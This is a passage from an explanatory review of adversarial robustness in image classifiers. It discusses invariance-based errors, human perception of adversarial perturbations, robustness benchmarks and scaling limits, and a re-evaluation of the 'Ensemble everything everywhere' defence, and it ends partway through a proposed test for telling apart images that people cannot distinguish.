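| Adversarial training, L-infinity bound of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

All the defended networks did worse than the undefended one. The L-infinity percentages come from few images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks with L-infinity bounds from 0 to 0.4. As the bound increased, the networks resisted ordinary attacks better but agreed with people less often on the edited digits. A network trained with a bound of 0.2 also did worse than an undefended one on edits of 0.3 or more, although such training gives little protection against ordinary attacks of that size.

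One defence was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4, but it still often disagreed with people about the edited digits. On the 100 automated edits of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels for the edited images only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the bound alters the correct label.

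### Why no norm bound avoids both errors

The photograph of a Labrador with a numbered tag shows why this happens. Turning the 3 on the tag into an 8 changed the image by an L2 norm of about 4.2, while replacing the television static changed it by about 79. If a classifier that has to read the tag keeps the same label under every change of up to 5, it must still answer "3" after the tag has become an 8. If its label is guaranteed only for changes smaller than 4.2, new static may still change the answer. Guaranteeing the label for all changes as large as the static would make the classifier ignore the tag.

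Tramèr and colleagues describe a general tradeoff between two kinds of error. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an input a different correct label. A classifier that is constant within a bound larger than ε* must make invariance errors, where it gives the same label to inputs whose correct labels differ. With a smaller bound, it may still be too sensitive to larger changes that preserve the correct label. No bound avoids both problems if some changes that preserve the correct label are larger than some that alter it.

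A network can learn to ignore a change that turns one digit into another and still do well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to datasets being too tidy. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so simple properties can predict the class unusually well. For example, an 8 tends to have more bright pixels than other digits. In their mathematical version, one feature is ±0.5 and defines the true class, while another is ±1 and almost always has the same sign in the cleaned-up data. A classifier that uses only the second feature gives the same answer after any change of up to 0.99, but a change just above 0.5 can reverse the first feature and with it the true class. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem on MNIST, though networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

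There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and showed that random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. They expected the trade-off to affect photographs once networks became robust enough, but in 2020 they could demonstrate it in trained networks only on MNIST.

These results can be reconciled with Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made the differences networks ignore more like those people ignore, because the two studies test different images. Metamers are generated from noise and can be any distance from the original, and adversarial training seems to remove many of the meaningless patterns that a standard network accepts. Invariance-based examples lie close to the original, where adversarial training trains the network to keep the same label whatever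 the change. The same training can therefore make a network more like people on metamers and less like them on invariance-based examples.

### Would a perceptual bound help?

An ideal distance would put every image of a class closer to every other image of that class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classifying every image correctly. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to label any new image, because the nearest example would always be of the right class.

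A bound based on what people can tell apart needs much less than this. It has to exclude every change a person could notice, but it doesn't have to place a tabby closer to a Persian than to a dog. If a viewer attending to the tag can't tell two photographs apart, the viewer reads the same number on both, so requiring a classifier to give them the same label can't cause an invariance error by that viewer's standard. The drawback is that the bound also excludes obvious but harmless changes.

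LPIPS only estimates this limit, and it is least reliable for small details because it averages squared differences over all positions in a layer. If the edit to the tag affects nine positions in a 56 by 56 grid, that layer would contribute at most √(9 × 2/3,136), or about 0.08, to the distance, assuming no negative activations. Laidlaw and colleagues used a bound of 0.5. Deeper layers could add more, because each position there depends on a larger part of the image, but the formula doesn't guarantee that an edit to an important detail will fall outside the bound. A safer bound would have to vary between images and depend on what the classifier is for.

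### How much of image space a network accepts

Metamers and edited digits are individual examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%, and repeated this up to a million times per class. To estimate how many dimensions the resulting images spanned, they used the participation ratio:

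$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of their principal directions. If three variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 3. If the only nonzero variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. A second estimate uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, and tends to be too low when the true dimension is high.

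CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, which is the highest possible result.

| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | About 10 | About 20 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |
| Accepted by a standard network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |

Across 18 networks, those whose accepted images spanned more dimensions had lower robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the images accepted by a standard ResNet-50 spanned over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, and the images it accepted for a string of random letters spanned as many dimensions as those it accepted for "a photo of a bedroom".

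Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of images that a network calls "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog must be close to it. In a simplified model, the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space, and the expected squared distance to it from a random image includes the term (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this term is about 510 for d = 10 and only 2 for d = 3,060. The ellipsoid's limited size adds to the distance, and in their simulation the total fell from about 500 to about 50. However, an attack with the usual L-infinity bound of 8/255 has a squared L2 norm of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The simplified model explains why the set is relatively close, but not why such small attacks succeed. In real networks, the measured squared distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose.

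The method of collecting the images makes the correlation with robustness less surprising. If a network is easy to fool, the search reaches 90% after a very small change and stops, so the image is still almost entirely noise. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, close to the standard network's figure. The dimension of a network's set therefore partly measures how easy the network is to fool when the search starts from noise. The 90% threshold may add to the effect. Robust networks typically give the correct class only 60 to 70% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, while standard networks often give it 95% or more, so reaching 90% takes a more extreme image for a robust network.

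Another problem with the comparison with people is that it uses natural photographs to represent everything people would accept as a cat, which is a much larger set. That larger set includes every cat photograph with a little invisible noise added. Since the noise can go in any direction, the human set, strictly speaking, has all 3,072 dimensions. So does the network's set, because a small enough change in any direction leaves its confidence above 90%. The gap between 10 and 3,060 therefore reflects how evenly the images vary across directions, not how many directions are available.

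Invisible noise alone would hardly affect that gap. If each pixel value in the photographs has a standard deviation of about 0.25, their total variance is 192. Random noise of up to 4/255 per value adds only about 0.25 to that total, so the participation ratio stays near 10. Including other images that people would accept could raise the ratio much more. Suppose a recognisable cat fills a quarter of the frame and random static fills the rest. If the cat's quarter still has a ratio of 10, the ratio for the whole set of such pictures is about 234, close to the figure for the most robust networks. Photographs rarely look like this, but most people would still say the picture shows a cat. The human figure could therefore be far higher than 10, depending on which images count.

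The pictures are better evidence of a mismatch. A standard network is over 90% confident that certain images of noise are cats, but people would see no cat in them. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still accepted sets with ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and examples from those sets were unrecognisable. In a more robust network with an accuracy of 71%, the three classes with the lowest ratios (80 to 140) gave recognisable images of deer, dogs and horses. This fits the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise.

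Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks probably can't become fully robust until these sets have far fewer dimensions. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so the correlation can't show whether reducing it would make a network more robust. A direct test would train otherwise identical networks with and without a penalty on the dimension, then attack both starting from photographs.

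## Small image changes that alter what people see

Definitions based on norm bounds, perceptual distances and doppelgängers all rely on human judgement as the standard for when a classifier is wrong. This works best if the changes that mislead classifiers don't affect people. Since 2018, several experiments have tested whether they do by showing people adversarial perturbations, which are changes calculated to make a network mislabel an image. Some perturbations only slightly biased people's choices, while others changed nine answers in ten. The effect depended on the size of the change and, above all, on the network used to calculate it.

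### Perturbations seen for a fifteenth of a second

An attacker normally calculates a perturbation from a network's gradients, but nobody can read gradients from a person's brain. However, a perturbation that fools several networks at once often fools networks the attacker has never seen. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such perturbations also fool people. They designed each one to fool ten convolutional networks, and put a filter in front of each network that blurred the image away from its centre, much as the eye does. The perturbations pushed dogs towards cats, spiders towards snakes and broccoli towards cabbage, or the reverse. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of 255 levels, four times the common bound of 8, and people could see the change.

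Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then 200 milliseconds of high-contrast noise, and chose between the two classes. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered images, so a weak effect of the image changes can show up in their error rate. Brief viewing also limits feedback between brain areas, which probably makes human vision more like the one-way processing in these networks.

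People made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals, but any added noise might have this effect. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which preserves its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The upright perturbations fooled two further networks 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed these networks' labels on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most participants also made more errors with the upright version, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) analysed the same data and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

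Flipping the perturbation doesn't rule out every kind of damage, because an upright perturbation might hide the edges that distinguish a dog from a cat without looking like either animal. Veerabadran and colleagues found some sign of this in an untimed version with cats and dogs, where people misnamed 13.5% of images with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one.

A better test of targeted bias used images for which both answers were wrong. For example, participants saw an aeroplane that the program had altered to look more like either a dog or a cat, and had to choose between those two animals. They chose the target significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. They would have no reason to do so if the perturbations only made the original object harder to see. These perturbations were slightly larger, at 40 levels, and the bias was significant only when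 people answered quickly.

Elsayed and colleagues suggested two explanations for why people with more time seemed to resist the perturbations. Feedback in the brain might make people robust in general, or people might be vulnerable to other perturbations that researchers cannot find using feedforward networks.

### Choosing between two altered copies

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used perturbations of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both copies plainly showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them by identifying it. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in how the program altered the copies.

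| The two copies | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One made more like its own class, the other less | 3 to 5 points | The perturbation sharpens one copy or blurs the other |
| One pushed towards a new class, the other given the same perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | One copy looks more distorted |
| Each pushed towards a different new class | 5 to 7 points | The question is odd, so people may interpret it differently |

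The design in the last row is the most convincing. In some blocks, participants had to choose the copy that looked more like one target class, and in other blocks the copy that looked more like the other. Their choices changed with the question, although the image pairs were the same. Someone who preferred the sharper or less distorted copy would have chosen the same one both times.

The bias was small. With changes of at most 2 levels, people in this experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. If the perturbation determines a share p of the choices and people guess the rest, the rate is p + (1 − p)/2, so 52% corresponds to a p of only 4%. A network not used to design the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time, or a p of about 71%. When people had to classify a single altered image, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. Perturbations of this size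 can therefore influence a close comparison without changing the class people see.

Even so, at a rate of 52%, whether people can tell two images apart depends on the standard used. If people must do no better than guessing, these pairs don't count as matching, because the choices depend on the difference between the copies. With a cut-off of 75% correct, they would still count. They could also be indiscriminable under Kamberov's definition, since a person may lean towards one copy without knowing that the two differ.

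Perturbations from both convolutional networks and transformers biased people's choices. In direct comparisons, participants more often chose the transformers' images as closer to the target class. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people tended to prefer images whose perturbations had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same statistical patterns in natural images. They doubted that this was mainly because the networks are structured like the brain, since transformers are less like the visual system than convolutional networks are but influenced people at least as much.

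### Perturbations guided by adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by changing the network that guided the perturbation. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with three versions adversarially trained with L2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw images for 200 milliseconds each, with no noise afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal.

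At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations guided by the robust network trained with a bound of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers, while those guided by the standard network had little effect. Perturbations guided by the robust network could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which they picked 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same budget did not steer people this way.

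These results count against both explanations that Elsayed and colleagues proposed. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how much the perturbations disrupted people's answers, so a longer look did not make people robust in general. The guiding networks also process images in only one direction, so such networks can find perturbations that work at these longer exposures. However, 800 milliseconds is much shorter than a leisurely look at a photograph.

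Whether 30 is a small budget depends on what it is compared with. The sizes below are for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change or distance | L2 norm |
|---|---|
| Every value changes by 2 levels out of 255 | 3.0 |
| Every value changes by 8 levels | 12.2 |
| Budget in the experiment | 30 |
| Every value changes by 32 levels | 48.7 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | about 130 |
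| Greatest possible distance | about 388 |

The budget is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, and Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random noise of this size doesn't stop people from recognising objects. But it is about ten times the bound used to train the guiding network, and more than enough to draw a new object, since Tramèr and colleagues had replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a norm of 19. Surprisingly, though, a program could find such changes for so many photographs and targets without any data from people.

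The direction of a change matters more than its size. Elsayed and colleagues' limit of 32 levels allows a norm of up to 48.7 on an image of this size, yet their perturbations raised the error rate by only a few percentage points. This is a rough comparison with Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, which used a different task and different exposure times. The comparison within Gaziv and colleagues' study is cleaner because only the guiding network changed.

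People were still less sensitive than the networks. Disrupting people's answers to the same degree took about twice the budget needed to disrupt those of another network of the same type. People also probably noticed many of the changes. The experiment didn't ask anyone to compare an altered image with its original, but people who see a dog in one and a bird in the other can tell the two apart. These pairs are therefore not adversarial metamers.

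### Later work on people and monkeys

The same method can make images easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used an adversarially trained network to strengthen the features of an image's correct class. People identified animals more accurately as the maximum size of these changes increased, while ordinary adjustments to lighting and contrast didn't help.

Talbot and colleagues then taught beginners to recognise moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue, starting with easier and more strongly enhanced images. On unaltered test images, the beginners' margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger than for people who had trained on random unaltered images. The training combined enhancement with the choice of easier images, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the perturbations alone. But because the test images were unaltered, the gain suggests that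 the network had emphasised features that are useful for the real task.

Recordings from monkeys show that image perturbations can target particular groups of neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They typically fitted a network model to about ten recording sites at a time, designed perturbations overnight to raise activity at chosen sites, and showed the altered images the next day. In tests that targeted combinations of sites, the intended change in activity was about two and a half times as large as the unintended change. The model predicted which targets would be easiest to shift, but it overestimated how large and precise the shifts would be. The researchers judged the perturbations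 nearly imperceptible by eye, but they did not test what the monkeys perceived.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that, among models fitted to human brain scans, adversarially trained ones had brain-like responses to targeted perturbations but standard ones did not. Most of its analyses used changes below the threshold for noticing noise, as measured in a small pilot experiment. The scans came from an existing collection, so the effect of these perturbations on human brains remains unknown.

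### Which label is the true one?

Suppose a program alters a photograph of a dog until most people see a bird, and a classifier labels the result "bird". That answer is correct if the task is to name what people see. But it would be marked as an error if the altered image kept its original label, as with the edited number on the dog's tag.

At a budget of 30, an attack on a standard classifier may not change people's answers, while an attack on an adversarially trained one often changes both the classifier's answer and people's. If both classifiers had low robust accuracy at this budget, most of the standard one's failures would therefore be genuine errors, but many of the adversarially trained one's could be cases where the correct label had changed. Testers can tell these cases apart by asking people to label the altered images without showing them the originals.

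The people who relabel the images may also disagree with each other. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits that lay on the boundary between two classes for a network, or that two networks labelled differently. They collected 116,715 usable answers from 246 people on nearly 20,000 images, and answers varied on more than half of them. After tuning networks to individual participants, they could generate images that made two particular people give different answers more often than random images did.

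A shape that half of all viewers read as a 3 and half as a 5 has no single human label, so a better test is whether the classifier's uncertainty matches the disagreement among people. Tuning one network on people's answers raised the correlation between the two from 0.08 to 0.74. Labeling images by majority vote would hide the disagreement and overrate a classifier that confidently chose the majority answer.

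Human judgement is also the wrong standard for some tasks. If someone alters a photograph of a harmless skin lesion so that doctors think it is cancerous, the lesion is still harmless, so the doctors and any classifier that agrees with them are wrong. Only a tissue test could show the error. Elsayed and colleagues made a similar point about prime numbers, where the right answer does not depend on what people say. They avoided most of the problem by using perturbations that they expected not to change the class someone with unlimited time would choose. They wrote that experiments that try to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of correct labels than human judgement.

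Adversarial metamers largely avoid the need for relabelling because the viewer sees the same class in both images, though that class may be wrong.

### Shared features don't make a network's labels reliable

If changes computed from a network make people see a bird in a photograph of a dog, the network and people must rely on some of the same features to recognize birds. Otherwise the changes would look like meaningless noise, as those from standard networks usually do. The shared features may be shallow, though. Someone who has to choose among nine animals might pick "frog" because of a green patch.

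Researchers had already disagreed about whether people and networks respond alike to more obvious adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the labels that machines gave to patterns, television static and altered photographs. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. When they controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell almost to chance, and they attributed much of what remained to educated guesses from features such as colour. This criticism applies less to Gaziv and colleagues' results, because people could give many different answers for the same photograph depending on which category the changes targeted. But it is a good reason not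 to treat a correct choice from a short list as proof that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

Even if a network shared deep features with people, its labels could still be unreliable. Suppose a network adds up two kinds of evidence for "bird": h, which people also use, and q, which people ignore. The network answers "bird" when h + q is at least 1, and people answer "bird" when h is at least 0.6. An attack that raises both h and q to 0.7 changes both answers. But the network also labels an image with h = 0 and q = 1 "bird", although people see no bird in it. Attacks on the network can therefore produce images that mislead people, and the same network can make confident mistakes that no person would make.

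In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator trained on photographs to search for pictures that two of the classifiers labelled differently, for example "lion" and "race car". The search produced 1,008 images. For each image, ten people chose between the two labels with no time limit.

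Each classifier agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of answers to the images designed for it, while the majority vote of the other viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. For every image, two of the classifiers gave opposite answers, so each human answer had to match exactly one of them. The average across the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, and is not evidence of a mismatch. But no classifier did clearly better than the others, whereas one that divided images into classes as people do would have matched people's answers in most of its comparisons. Whenever people agreed on one of the two labels, one of the two robust classifiers preferred the other label.

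Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to create the images, so the design did not fix their average at 50%. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* likewise cites evidence that robust networks still make a different pattern of errors from people.

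These figures don't estimate how often robust classifiers disagree with people about ordinary photographs, because the search selected images on which such classifiers disagree with each other. The images also weren't small changes to photographs, so the disagreements don't contradict the robustness that adversarial training is meant to provide within its bound. The networks also differed from those Gaziv and colleagues used to mislead people. Their main network was trained with an L2 bound, while the four classifiers here were trained with an L-infinity bound, and Gaziv and colleagues had found that L-infinity networks steered people less well. Running both experiments on the same network would show directly how much its ability to mislead people reveals about its own errors.

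## What accuracy and robustness scores show about reliability

Researchers usually publish a classifier's ordinary accuracy, measured on unaltered test images, and often its robust accuracy, measured under attack within a norm bound. Neither score measures how consistently the classifier labels images that people cannot tell apart, and a classifier can do well on one of these three tests and badly on another.

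### Why a good score on one test does not carry over

Ordinary accuracy measures performance on typical images, so it can miss the rare errors that an attack searches for. Suppose one in a billion of the allowed changes to each photograph makes the network mislabel it. A tester who tried 1,000 random changes on each of 10,000 photographs would probably see no errors, because ten million tries would find 0.01 on average. An attacker who follows the gradient might find an error for every photograph. RobustBench lists a network with ordinary training that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under attack with an L-infinity bound of 8/255.

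Robust accuracy is not a reliable guide to consistency either. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 could still change its answer when one sample of television static replaces another that looks the same, because the change is far outside the bound. A classifier that fails only when the changes are visible, like stripes on a plain wall, can have low robust accuracy even though it never gives different answers to a test photograph and one that looks the same.

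### A failed attack gives only an upper bound

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a bound of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each, so there are up to 17³⁰⁷² (about 10³⁷⁸⁰) possible images, too many to test them all. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better search might succeed. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues point out.

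A mathematical proof can provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. One small network on RobustBench has an accuracy of 32.64% under attack and a proven accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But this network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and it is the only one in the CIFAR-10 table with a listed proof.

RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which target the weak points of a particular defence. It ranks networks by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. The top network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), scores 73.71%. The table shows this score and several others for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

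| Network | Year | No attack | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adversarial training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations | 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable neural ODE, built on an existing robust network | 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Leading network | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
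| Leading network with MeanSparse, which removes small variations in activations | 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse seemed to improve the leading network's score by 1.6 percentage points when tested with AutoAttack alone. An adaptive attack then brought the modified network's score below that of the original.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a highest AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet of 62.12% at the usual bound of 4/255, for a 2024 network that also uses MeanSparse. This figure may also be too high, because adaptive attacks cut the scores of two MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 and 3.1 points. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest network dated from 2024.

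### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Robustness papers seldom report how accurate their networks would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel looked up that figure for 30 robust ImageNet networks and found they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than networks of the same architecture with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average gap was 7.6 points, though for more than half of those networks Bunzel had to use a similar architecture instead of the same one.

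Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unattacked images depends on how common attacks are. The 30 ImageNet networks had an average robust accuracy of 46.7%. If their ordinary counterparts fail on every attacked image, the robust networks make fewer errors overall only when attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs (8.5 divided by 8.5 + 46.7). That is a high share for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but perhaps not for a filter that people are trying to get past. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious.

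### How high a robustness score can go

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas to the results. One of these has the form

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where L is the loss on the CIFAR-10 test images (a measure that combines errors on the original and attacked versions), N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Even with perfectly realistic images and unlimited computing power, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations,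 or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

This limit applies to one family of networks and one way of training them, and the prediction is extrapolated far beyond the data. A different method could have a smaller E. However, Bartoldson and colleagues also found a reason no classifier that classifies images as people do could score 100%.

Their best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled those attacked images, with an average accuracy of about 64%. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%. The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because too few people recognised the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

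The benchmark still counts the original label as correct. A classifier that labels these images as people see them would lose up to 727 of 10,000 points, which limits it to about 92.7%. To score higher, it would have to label pictures "horse" when people no longer see a horse in them. This is the same invariance error that Tramèr and colleagues produced with edited digits.

The ceiling depends on the network under attack. A more robust network could face more invalid images, because attacks on adversarially trained networks more often change what people see. The 90.46% is not a robust accuracy for people, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody searched for the changes most likely to mislead the three participants. Such a search might bring their score well below 90%. The close match between the 90.46% and the predicted limit for networks may be partly a coincidence.

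Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid images out of the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. But they checked only the images that the network got wrong. Some of the 7,371 images it got right may also have lost their original class, and the network's answers on those still count as correct even though people would reject them. A fairer correction would have people label a sample of those 7,371 images too.

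### A defence with human-looking perturbations

Another way to argue that a network is reliable is to show that changes designed to mislead it make sense to people. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence with this property. The network receives noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, and small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the possible classes. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores in three steps:

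1. Within each layer, subtract the highest score, so that a very confident layer cannot dominate.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Use the third-highest remaining score for each class as its final score.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense aims to force an attacker to mislead several layers at once. They reported a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. When they started from a blank image and changed it, with no limit on the size of the change, until the network classified it as a cat, the result had cat-like features, as it often does with adversarially trained networks.

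Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) independently evaluated the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* and found that its original tests had been too weak. The defence suffered from gradient masking, which means that the gradient near an image does not point towards the nearest errors. In one check, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should then have succeeded every time, but it succeeded in only 60% of cases.

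The evaluators trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset, adding one improvement at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack computed on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
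| Gradients also averaged over the network's random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search, which shows that CrossMax had done more to keep the attack from finding errors than to prevent them.

The cat-like pictures gave the wrong impression because a search from a blank image makes large changes, so it depends on how the network's scores vary over long distances. Robust accuracy depends on how the scores behave within 8/255 of a photograph, where this network's jumped up and down. A network can therefore produce meaningful-looking perturbations without being robust.

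The evaluators also made an error, which Fort found. Their first attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's limit from the previous stage's output, so the final changes could be ten times as large as the bound allowed. The corrected results above still refute the claim of high robustness, although the defence does better than an ordinary network, which has a robust accuracy of zero. The evaluators recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program to prevent such mistakes.

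### Comparing the errors of people and models

Two classifiers with the same score can make very different mistakes. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared the errors of people and networks on photographs with 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise, rotation and low contrast. The data included about 83,000 human answers, each a choice among 16 categories.

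One study compared how often people and networks mistook each category for each other one. For example, a network might label 30% of distorted cat images as dogs but only 2% of distorted dog images as cats, a difference of 0.28. Breadth is the share of category pairs with any such difference, and strength is the average size of the difference in those pairs. People had slight biases across many pairs (breadth 0.71, strength 0.04), while networks had strong biases in fewer pairs (breadth 0.54, strength 0.14). Three standard networks were about as accurate as people overall, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this contrast.

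Training on distorted images reduced the strength of the biases to the human level or below, but they were still narrower than people's. A group of six newer models, including CLIP, had a breadth of 0.50 when the researchers pooled the data for each kind of distortion, compared with 0.92 for people. An earlier benchmark had rated these six models the most human-like in their errors.

Breadth exaggerates the contrast somewhat because it counts a pair even if the difference is tiny. Someone who occasionally guesses or presses the wrong button will therefore appear to have weak biases nearly everywhere, whereas ordinary networks give the same answer to the same image every time. But random slips are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because networks also concentrated more of their errors on a single wrong category, even after Caglar and colleagues allowed for the number of errors.

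All of these distortions were visible, and the study included no adversarially trained networks. Reznik and colleagues tested such networks on generated pictures that two robust classifiers labelled differently. Even when all ten viewers chose the same label, each classifier agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time on the pictures designed for it, so ambiguous pictures do not explain the poor match with people. In a simulation, a classifier that reproduced people's answer probabilities agreed with them at least 85.5% of the time on such pictures.

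Reznik and colleagues found no clear link between robust accuracy and agreement with people among their 17 other classifiers. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because all 17 came from the top 24 on the leaderboard and so had fairly similar scores. They also describe earlier work on pictures that an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one labelled differently, in which people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training may therefore make a classifier agree more with people even if further gains in robust accuracy do not.

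Bartoldson and colleagues tested GPT-4, a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text), on the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their network. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly, compared with about 64% for people. The attack had not targeted GPT-4, so this result suggests that it shared some of the network's weaknesses. But GPT-4, unlike the people, did not label the original images, so it may simply have struggled with photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. GPT-4 is also much older than today's leading models.

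CLIP's similarity scores can be misleading too, because a high score doesn't guarantee that a picture matches the text. Salvatore and colleagues report that a photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple matching description such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25. By adjusting the noise, they could raise its score to 0.6, both for a real description and for a string of random letters.

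### A test with images that people cannot tell apart

None of these scores gives the rate at which a classifier separates pairs that people have tried and failed to tell apart. The same-different study by Laidlaw and colleagues comes closest, but five judgements per pair were too few to establish that any particular pair was indistinguishable. A test of a finished classifier could work as follows:

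1. **Sampling.** Choose 400 photographs at random from the kind of images that the classifier will handle. Choosing photographs that are easy to attack would inflate the result.
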